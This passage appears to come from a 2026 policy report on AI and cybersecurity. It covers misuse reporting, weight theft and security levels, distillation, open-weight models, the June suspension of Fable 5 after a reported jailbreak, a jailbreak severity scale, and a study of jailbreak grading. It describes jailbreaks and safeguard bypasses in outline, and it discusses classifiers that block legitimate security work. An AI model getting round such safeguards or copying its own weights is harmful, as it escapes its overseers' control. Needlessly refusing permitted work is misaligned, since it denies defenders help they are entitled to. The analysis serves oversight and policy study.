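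This channel could address attackers who spread their work over several models. But an attacker who buys an ordinary account and lies about being a security tester has not obviously gained unauthorised access or used a jailbreak, so members may disagree about whether they can share the attacker's details. Developers outside the Frontier Model Forum do not take part yet, although the Forum plans to invite others. The agreement also does not help victims, and the Forum told a government workshop in May 2026 that it is not involved in mandatory reporting.

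Outsiders know little about how much the members share. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) called the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear. The Forum has since said that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gave no figures or examples. The most specific account of its use is Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which reported that the three members were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors extracting results from their models. That use protects the companies' own products and doesn't show whether they also exchange the names of hackers.

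The government's channels are newer. *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, in The Straits Times, reports that in July the White House set up the clearinghouse for software flaws from the June executive order. The clearinghouse deals with the flaws, not the people exploiting them. *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, in The Vanguard USA, describes the three agencies' October guidance, which invites companies to share control incidents and near misses with two federal centres but excludes misuse from its definitions.

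NIST may fill that gap. In November 2026 it published a road map based on a workshop with more than 400 participants. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its main guide to handling computer incidents, adding a part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly another on misuse and malfunctions. NIST will also examine what AI companies should log and how they should share evidence. Participants wanted contracts that require resellers and cloud providers to notify others of incidents and preserve evidence. No one can use the planned channel yet, the road map has no deadlines, and NIST's guidance is voluntary.

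### Objections to wider reporting

The Frontier Model Forum disagrees with GovAI about near misses. It argues that broad reporting duties produce so many reports that officials miss the important ones, and that companies should share near misses voluntarily. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a narrow definition of what must be reported, but the worry about volume is reasonable. According to one estimate in the nine-industry study, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

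The 832 accounts in Anthropic's study, however, average fewer than 70 a month. A small office could sort that many short notices by severity and ask for more detail on the worst, though it would receive more than that, since Anthropic says it banned other accounts too and other developers would also report. Sending a short notice first and the analysis later would also address the Forum's complaint that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports. The Forum also warns that a duty to report doesn't give the recipient the capacity to respond. That objection is harder to answer, and governments would have to pay for the staff.

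Companies also fear that a report will be used as evidence against them in court. In a survey cited by the nine-industry study, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. GovAI's safe harbours are meant to address this fear. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had earlier proposed something similar, along with a scheme in which developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. But victims may have a fair claim against a developer that ignored obvious misuse, so a sensible safe harbour would stop lawyers from using the report itself while leaving the company liable for what it did.

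Publishing a report can alert attackers and show them how they were detected. But a developer that leaves an attacker's account open to learn more lets the attack continue, and closing the account alerts the attacker anyway. The practical answer is to tell victims, officials and other developers privately and publish later. Anthropic's September report included attackers' server addresses, but only after the company had disrupted the operations.

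Customers have reason to worry about what a report reveals, because prompts, outputs and records of an agent's actions can contain business secrets or personal data. Participants in NIST's workshop saw a tension between keeping these records as evidence and protecting the people they describe. Stolen keys make this worse because the thief's requests are mixed with the customer's in the same account. Developers could keep the full records and share only what each recipient needs, such as the target, the time and the attacker's addresses. If governments also specified which data companies must keep, as GovAI recommends, customers would at least know what was being stored.

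The most serious objection to reporting is that attackers will move to another model. OpenAI's reports suggest that many already use several. Sharing indicators makes it harder for attackers to move between the big companies' models, but it doesn't help with open-weight models, because their developers have no logs of how they are used.

Switching models still takes attackers effort. One criminal in Anthropic's September report tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. People wouldn't go to that trouble if any model would do. A victim who has been warned and has changed the stolen passwords is also safer, whichever model the attacker tries next.

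## Stolen, distilled and openly released models

Filters, account monitoring and misuse reports all depend on the developer running the model. Each request then passes through the developer's systems, which can refuse it, record it or link it to earlier requests from the same customer. The developer can also cut off a user's access. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key to Anthropic's models and could reach Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic ended their access within 90 minutes of discovering it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog's account of the company's report.

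A developer can't cut off someone who has a copy of the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. That person needs only computers and a description of the model's structure. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, thinks an attacker might work out the structure from the weights. It estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million. Disclosure is also less useful, because whoever holds the weights can train the model further and change the abilities the published tests measured.

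Developers lose control of a model when someone steals its weights or trains a new model on its outputs, or when they publish the weights themselves.

### Theft of model weights

RAND interviewed 32 specialists for *Securing AI Model Weights* and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each by the kind of attacker that a system at that level should probably be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

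| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside security tests, staff always available to respond |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme |
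| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption while the model runs |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, suppliers restricted to the most trusted |

Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of a model's weights because the files are so large. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to 1 megabyte per second, a thief needs about 23 days to copy them, which gives the security team time to notice. The developer can still serve customers because text answers are tiny compared with the weights.

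RAND's specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people, which others considered impractical.

In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet reach security level 5 (SL5), and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns that level into 43 requirements and aims for protection against nation states by 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which developers have to plan years ahead.

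### The EU's security goal

California requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. In the EU Code of Practice, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* goes further and requires each signatory to set a "security goal" naming the attackers its defences should withstand. These must include insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any others the company should expect given its models' current and probable future capabilities.

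The company must then take measures that meet the goal. The Code's list includes a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption, background checks on staff with access, limits on how much data can leave through the software that reads the weights, and staged attacks to test the defences. A company can substitute other measures if they achieve the same objectives. The company must also guard against a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems.

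The Code requires a company to tell the AI Office how far its measures match international standards or other guidance. It names RAND's report as an example but doesn't prescribe a RAND level. If companies use the report, the Office can compare them on one scale. But a company that expects only criminals and insiders to try to steal its models could set a modest security goal and meet it, unless the Office objects that states will try too.

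The duty ends once a developer publishes a model's weights. It also doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. This exemption will cover more closed models as open ones improve. It could be hard to apply, because a model can be weaker than an open one overall but better at hacking.

### What developers say they meet

Anthropic states publicly which attackers its defences don't cover. Its security standard for its most capable models, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), is meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new zero-days from its scope, and says no frontier developer can currently stop them. Anthropic amended the standard in May 2025 to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The earlier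 text explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

ASL-3 seems to fall a little short of RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates. Anthropic recommends a higher standard for the industry. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the third version of the company's policy calls for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names SL4.

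The risk report lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. The public version blacks out caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Withholding the caveats makes sense because they would show a thief which controls to attack first, but outsiders then can't tell how well the controls work.

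Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security in April 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Mythos had become capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers, and that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

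Anthropic aims to finish most of a longer list of improvements by July 2027. It is also testing isolated networks, which RAND's highest security level requires. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, but had not focused on the accompanying physical security. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

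The risk report predicts that model weights will become harder to protect. Developers are adding data centres whose operators vary in how well they protect them, and better models help thieves as well as defenders. Measures against other kinds of misuse, such as checking customers more strictly and making outputs harder to copy, also make stealing the weights a relatively more attractive way to get a model without safeguards.

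### Distillation

Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The new model's developer sends the existing model thousands of requests and uses its answers as training examples. The new model learns to answer in a similar way with far less computing power than training from scratch would take. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. RAND lists distillation by outsiders among its 38 ways to attack a model.

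The original developer's filters apply only while the operator is collecting answers. The operator owns the new model and can run it without filters, sell access to it or publish its weights.

In 2026, American developers accused Chinese companies of copying their models on a large scale through distillation, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Frontier Model Forum to detect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July statement on the company's website that "industrial-scale" operations, backed by an authoritarian state, were letting China build much better models than its chip supply would normally allow. He believes distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones, but not level with them.

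The companies alleging distillation compete with those they accuse. The main evidence is in the accusers' own logs, so outsiders cannot easily check the scale of any distillation. A strong model from a developer with few chips doesn't prove distillation, since the developer may have found better training methods.

A model that does well in general but poorly at tasks that closed models refuse may have been distilled from one of them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, a Chinese model, is much weaker than its American rivals at developing exploits. If closed models refuse to write exploits for ordinary customers, transcripts collected through ordinary accounts would contain few exploits for a new model to learn from. Safeguards on the original model would then also limit what models distilled from it can do.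 But test results can't show how a developer trained its model, so this explanation remains conjecture.

Anthropic's technical response is to make its outputs less useful for training other models. Customers see a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the full text. On Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases much of the text between an agent's actions, because that text shows how the agent plans. Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on real transcripts. The defences clearly reduced what those models gained in agentic coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. As of the risk report, the paraphrasing covered only Fable 5, and Anthropic called its defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

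Anthropic treats a distillation attack as successful if it collects at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and leads to a real improvement in a high-risk skill. An operator could make the attack harder to detect by spreading the requests over many accounts, including ones rented from brokers.

Amodei also wants government policies to deter distillation and tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China. In a July open letter, American technology companies that support open-weight models said they prefer targeted legal and commercial measures against distillation, and Amodei agrees with that part of the letter. American contracts and lawsuits would do little to deter a foreign company with no American business.

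A developer that protected its weights and outputs could still leak the knowledge of how to build its model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation. Weight security can keep a particular model out of attackers' hands, but other developers may still be able to build one like it.

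### Why a developer cannot take back an open release

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the model's safeguards. Filters, logs and account bans run on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the download. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people with access to the weights can often reverse them easily. AISI's testers also met little resistance from recent open models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but this didn't prevent testing.

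Publishing a model is also irreversible. If the developer later finds a dangerous ability, it can publish a safer version, but people who downloaded the original can keep it, share it and run it where nobody is monitoring. The computer worm that University of Toronto researchers demonstrated in June 2026 ran on local copies of published models.

### Kimi K3 and the lag behind closed models

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American government testing bodies, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes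 simulated network attack*.

On ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model, scored 24 percent. The benchmark gives credit for partial progress, such as crashing the program. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choosing. The strongest closed models reached that outcome on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

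Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and it completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts. The two best closed models completed it in 6 and 7 of 10. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task.

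UK AISI and CAISI describe these results as preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the closed models' safeguards for testing, so an attacker might get more from Kimi K3 than from a higher-scoring closed model that refuses to help.

In AISI's tests, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

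Kimi K3's results roughly fit that estimate. It completed 17 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview. Those two models date from February and April 2026, which puts Kimi K3 about three to five months behind. This comparison relies on one simulated network, and AISI considers its network tests weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer of them.

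UK AISI also warns that the past lag doesn't predict whether open models will improve as suddenly as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did. It probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not adapt its test setup to get the most out of them. Better software around a model can also raise its score. In August, rud.is judged GLM 5.3, a newer, freely available model, to be as capable as Mythos 5, but gave no test results.

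Open models are also cheaper to run. At the developers' listed prices, a full attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker may accept that because about 70 attempts with it cost the same as one with Opus.

### The case for open weights

Defenders can use open models without needing a company's permission, as Hugging Face did after the July break-in. An organisation that hosts a model itself can also examine evidence of an intrusion, or check code for flaws, without sending either to another company. It can adapt the model to its own systems, and the developer can't withdraw or alter the organisation's copy. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models as a hedge for countries that could lose access to American closed ones, as happened for a time in June 2026, but they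 say this hedge is more politically exposed than people commonly assume.

Open weights also benefit independent researchers. Some safety research needs access to the weights, including part of AISI's own work on how models function internally. Outside testers can also repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, whereas a closed model may change or become unavailable.

Open models also put pressure on prices and give customers an alternative to a few large suppliers. Amodei accepts this and describes open models without dangerous abilities as a public good. Anthropic sells closed models, so this concession goes against its commercial interest, while its concerns about open models are consistent with that interest.

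Amodei and the companies that signed the open letter disagree mainly about who gains more from wide access. The letter asserts that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The main example in his statement is from biology, where attackers might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while defences take years. Software makers can often write a patch in days, so the example applies only partly to hacking, and best where patches are slow to reach users.

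### Proposed rules

In July 2026, reports suggested that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei points out that a ban would do little to prevent cyberattacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It would also deprive defenders of a tool that criminals could still download.

Amodei would instead require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, wherever they come from. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports his argument that President Trump's voluntary scheme should become mandatory and cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic's fuller proposal, released in June, would have developers test for these four risks and publish a summary of the results (Anthropic,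 2026). Developers would also have to protect their weights and hire an independent evaluator, and the authorities could block risky models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*.

Tests before release matter more for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of an open model can't correct a mistake after release. The tests would have to assume that users will remove the model's refusals and improve the software around it. Testers would also need to give the model many attempts at each task, and somebody would have to decide how much hacking ability is too much for release.

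The European Union already has part of such a rule. A company that has signed the Code may put a model on the market only if it judges the risks acceptable, and the Code lists initially withholding the weights as one possible safeguard. A signatory that wants to publish a model with strong hacking skills would have to justify that decision to the AI Office.

Rules like these are hard to apply to the developers who publish the strongest open models, most of whom are now in China. For example, officials tested Kimi K3 before its planned open release and published their findings, but had no power to delay the release. Amodei concedes that mandatory testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing AI-made biological weapons because doing so is in its interest. Cooperation on hacking seems less likely, because states also use hacking for espionage. Even so,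 published test results can warn defenders a few days or weeks before anyone can download a model.

### How much time weight security buys

If a closed model's weights stay secret, most attackers have to wait until an open model catches up. AISI estimates that this takes four to seven months from the closed model's release. GPT-6 Astra, which took over AISI's hardest simulated network, came out on 3 September 2026, so an open model of similar skill could appear between January and April 2027. It could arrive later because of the jump in ability, or sooner if distillation succeeds.

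Better security for model weights will mostly protect later models. Anthropic's current round of improvements should finish in July 2027, and the target for the SL5 standard is 2028 or 2029. By then, if openly released models keep trailing the leading ones by the same lag, anyone will be able to download a model as good at hacking as those that companies are guarding today.

Keeping a model secret delays the strongest states less than it delays others. Anthropic's account implies that a determined state could steal a frontier model now instead of waiting. But such a state would have little reason to share the model, so fewer organisations would face attacks that use it than after an open release.

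The months before open models catch up are useful only if defenders fix flaws in that time, ideally with the help of the closed models. A company that updates its software every week can fix many flaws in four months, but a hospital that needs a year to replace an old system can't finish in time, and weight security alone won't protect it.

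## Safeguards, verified access and the June 2026 suspension

A developer that runs its own model can decide what each customer gets from it. This is hard to decide for hacking tasks, because an attacker and a security tester may make the same request. Developers therefore check the request and, increasingly, the person making it. In June 2026 the US government concluded that a way around Anthropic's checks threatened national security, and Anthropic's two newest models went offline.

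### How a provider sorts requests

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the layers of protection around Claude Fable 5, the public version of its strongest model. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers check each exchange as it happens and block the reply if it or the request looks harmful. Anthropic also searches past conversations for patterns of misuse and keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Each layer sometimes fails, so Anthropic relies on attackers having to get past all of them.

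The classifiers are the main means of distinguishing attack from defence. In July, Anthropic published the four categories the classifiers use to sort cybersecurity requests.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests (break-ins that the owner has commissioned), writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can check users better |
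| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware, responding to an intrusion | Allow; any block is an error |

Anthropic concedes that the high-risk category covers work security professionals do every day. Fable refuses to help even with penetration tests that a client has commissioned, because a classifier cannot verify the contract.

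In vulnerability research, Anthropic wants Fable to find flaws that many widely available models can already find, because defenders then gain more than attackers. It blocks searches for flaws that only Fable could find. A blocked request can therefore become allowed when a competitor releases a better model, even if Fable has not changed.

Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Because attackers are rare, a wider margin can block many legitimate requests for each additional malicious one it stops. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1 in 1,000 cybersecurity requests is malicious, and that a classifier stops 99 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it stops 990 malicious ones and 49,950 legitimate ones. If a wider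 margin raised those rates to 99.9 and 10 percent, it would stop 9 more malicious requests and another 49,950 legitimate ones. That could still be worthwhile if those nine came from the most capable attackers. To reduce the disruption, Anthropic tells users when Fable has blocked a request and passes it to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

### Who gets the version with fewer safeguards

Anthropic provides verified access through its Mythos models. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. When both launched on 9 June 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall et al., 2026) dates the programme to 7 April, when Anthropic announced a restricted preview of a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic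 kept this pairing for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI also varies the safeguards by customer, as with Daybreak Red. In June it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners and told the government who they were.

According to Anthropic's July post, a check has to establish who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Identity is easier to establish, because a bank's security department or a power company can show that it exists and has systems to defend. Authorisation changes from job to job. A penetration tester may have permission to attack one client's network this month and another's the next, so approving the tester's firm doesn't show the developer whether a particular target has agreed. A thief who steals an approved customer's login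 also gets that customer's privileges, as happened when contractors used a key to reach Mythos Preview in April.

Organisation-level vetting probably favours large, established defenders. An independent researcher who finds flaws in open-source software may do as much good as a bank's security team but has less evidence to show an assessor. A researcher who can't get Mythos is left with Fable, which will refuse to help write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Software makers often want such proof before they treat a report as urgent. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, objects to "trigger-happy guardrails" on these grounds. She argues that the flaws remain in the software even if a model's safeguards make them harder to find.

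Defenders who are refused can turn to open-weight models, as Hugging Face did after the July break-in. Attackers can do the same without worrying about company policy.

### The directive of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out a week after the executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of new models. Several people told Fox Business that officials had described the launch to Anthropic as the order's first test (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had notified the government several times and nobody had objected.

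Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details beyond citing a "national security threat".

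At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available.

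The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains how far the letter stretched existing law. Lutnick cited powers to set interim controls on emerging technologies and to require licences where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and there was no precedent for applying country-specific rules to every foreigner. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

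Export controls are also a poor remedy for a jailbreak. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy can, and requiring licences for foreigners doesn't fix the flaw. The controls make more sense as a response to Chinese access to Mythos. Semafor reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials were concerned about such access, although it was unclear which organisation had gained it or how. If that was an important motive, much of the public argument about the jailbreak focused on the wrong issue.

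### How serious the jailbreak was

David Sacks, a White House adviser, made the administration's public case. According to Tom's Hardware, he said a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had got past the safeguards separating Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had "reluctantly" imposed the controls when Amodei refused. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls. A source close to Anthropic denied any refusal and said the company had received no details to act on.

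Anthropic responded that night in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding would, if the same standard were applied to everyone, "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

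On 30 June Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then Anthropic had repeated the work with other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

Moussouris read the Amazon researchers' paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that the researchers had obtained ordinary defensive help with repairing and testing code, and that no developer could remove that ability without making the model worse for defenders. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the decision. Moussouris noted that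 the other signatories had not read the paper.

This evidence favours Anthropic, with one reservation. The researchers had worked on published flaws and on flaws they had planted themselves. Comparing models on those flaws shows that the researchers got nothing special out of Fable, but not how Fable would have done with the same technique on a difficult, undiscovered flaw. Sacks's claim was about what the jailbreak could unlock, and Anthropic answered mostly with evidence about what it had unlocked. Testing Fable and its rivals on harder targets would have addressed the disagreement directly, but 90 minutes was not enough time to do that.

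### Government tests and the lifting of the controls

Testers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, examined Fable's safeguards during the suspension. According to Anthropic, they tested both the original version and an improved one, and agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that verdict applied to the original safeguards too, it weakens the case for pulling the models. But the public account of it comes from Anthropic, and strong safeguards can still have holes. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own documentation that Britain's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Both statements can be true if the British technique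 worked only on some requests.

Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases. As Moussouris had predicted, the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. A set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure then regained access to Mythos, while Glasswing's foreign partners were still waiting. On the same day, OpenAI said it was limiting GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by them, as Fox Business reported in *Trump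 administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable became available again the next day.

DW lists three conditions that Anthropic had accepted:

- to look for security risks and address them;
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report any malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to a Reuters report on the letter by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. Anthropic separately promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, and advance copies of its threat reports.

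The reporting condition is broader than anything in the American state laws because it has no threshold of deaths or damage and covers attacks that people direct. But it binds only one company through a letter, and the penalty for breaking it is the loss of a product that defenders also use.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the process before a House committee in July. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". Other departments had not reviewed the letter, and Kessler said the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution. The executive order forbids officials to turn its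 review scheme into a mandatory licence, but developers may see little difference after the June suspension, and one person familiar with the matter told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

### Scoring the jailbreak

Anthropic and its Glasswing partners responded by drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up a jailbreak's scores on four factors to get a provisional level. They can raise that level, for example if no quick fix exists, but cannot lower it.

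Capability gain is the first factor, and a jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than publicly available tools is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have scored high, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

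The table applies the factors to the June jailbreak, first on the published evidence and then on the assumption that officials were right about what it unlocked.

| Factor | Question for the assessor | Published evidence | If officials were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far beyond existing tools does it take an attacker? | Nowhere: every model tested could do the same | Far: it opened the hacking abilities of Mythos |
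| Breadth | On how many kinds of target or task does it work? | Several flaws, but exploit code for only one | Many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | Considerable: Moussouris describes several manual steps | Unclear |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker learn it? | Quite easily, since the requests resembled ordinary ones | Easily, if six companies found it within days |

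On the published evidence, the jailbreak scores CJS-0, and the last three rows don't count. If officials were right, it could reach high or critical. The scale thus reduces the dispute about recklessness and phone calls to whether the jailbroken model did anything that other public models could not, which a laboratory can test.

Anthropic drafted the scale after the episode, and it supports the position Anthropic had been arguing for. That isn't a reason to reject it, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's tools does matter less. But comparing each jailbreak with public tools misses increases in what those tools can do. If five companies release equally dangerous models and people can get the same help from all of them, a jailbreak of any one adds nothing to what the other four provide. Each jailbreak would score zero even if attackers were much better off than a year before.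 A regulator would need to track the rising baseline separately.

### When a broken safeguard does no harm

Assessors also have to decide whether a jailbreak worked, and automated graders can get this badly wrong. In January 2026, Riegler and colleagues ran 225 automatically generated attempts against each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, on explosives, phishing and hacking. Each company's model graded the other's replies. One researcher then read every reply marked as a success and counted it as harmful only if it gave specific steps that someone could carry out.

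| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 225 | 225 |
| Automated grader marked as successful | 137 (60.9%) | 90 (40.0%) |
| Human reader found harmful | 103 (45.8%) | 0 (0%) |

The grader had often given Claude credit for carefully structured refusals. A buyer who rejected any model with a jailbreak rate above 30 percent would have rejected both Claude and GPT-4o without learning that only GPT-4o had given out dangerous instructions.

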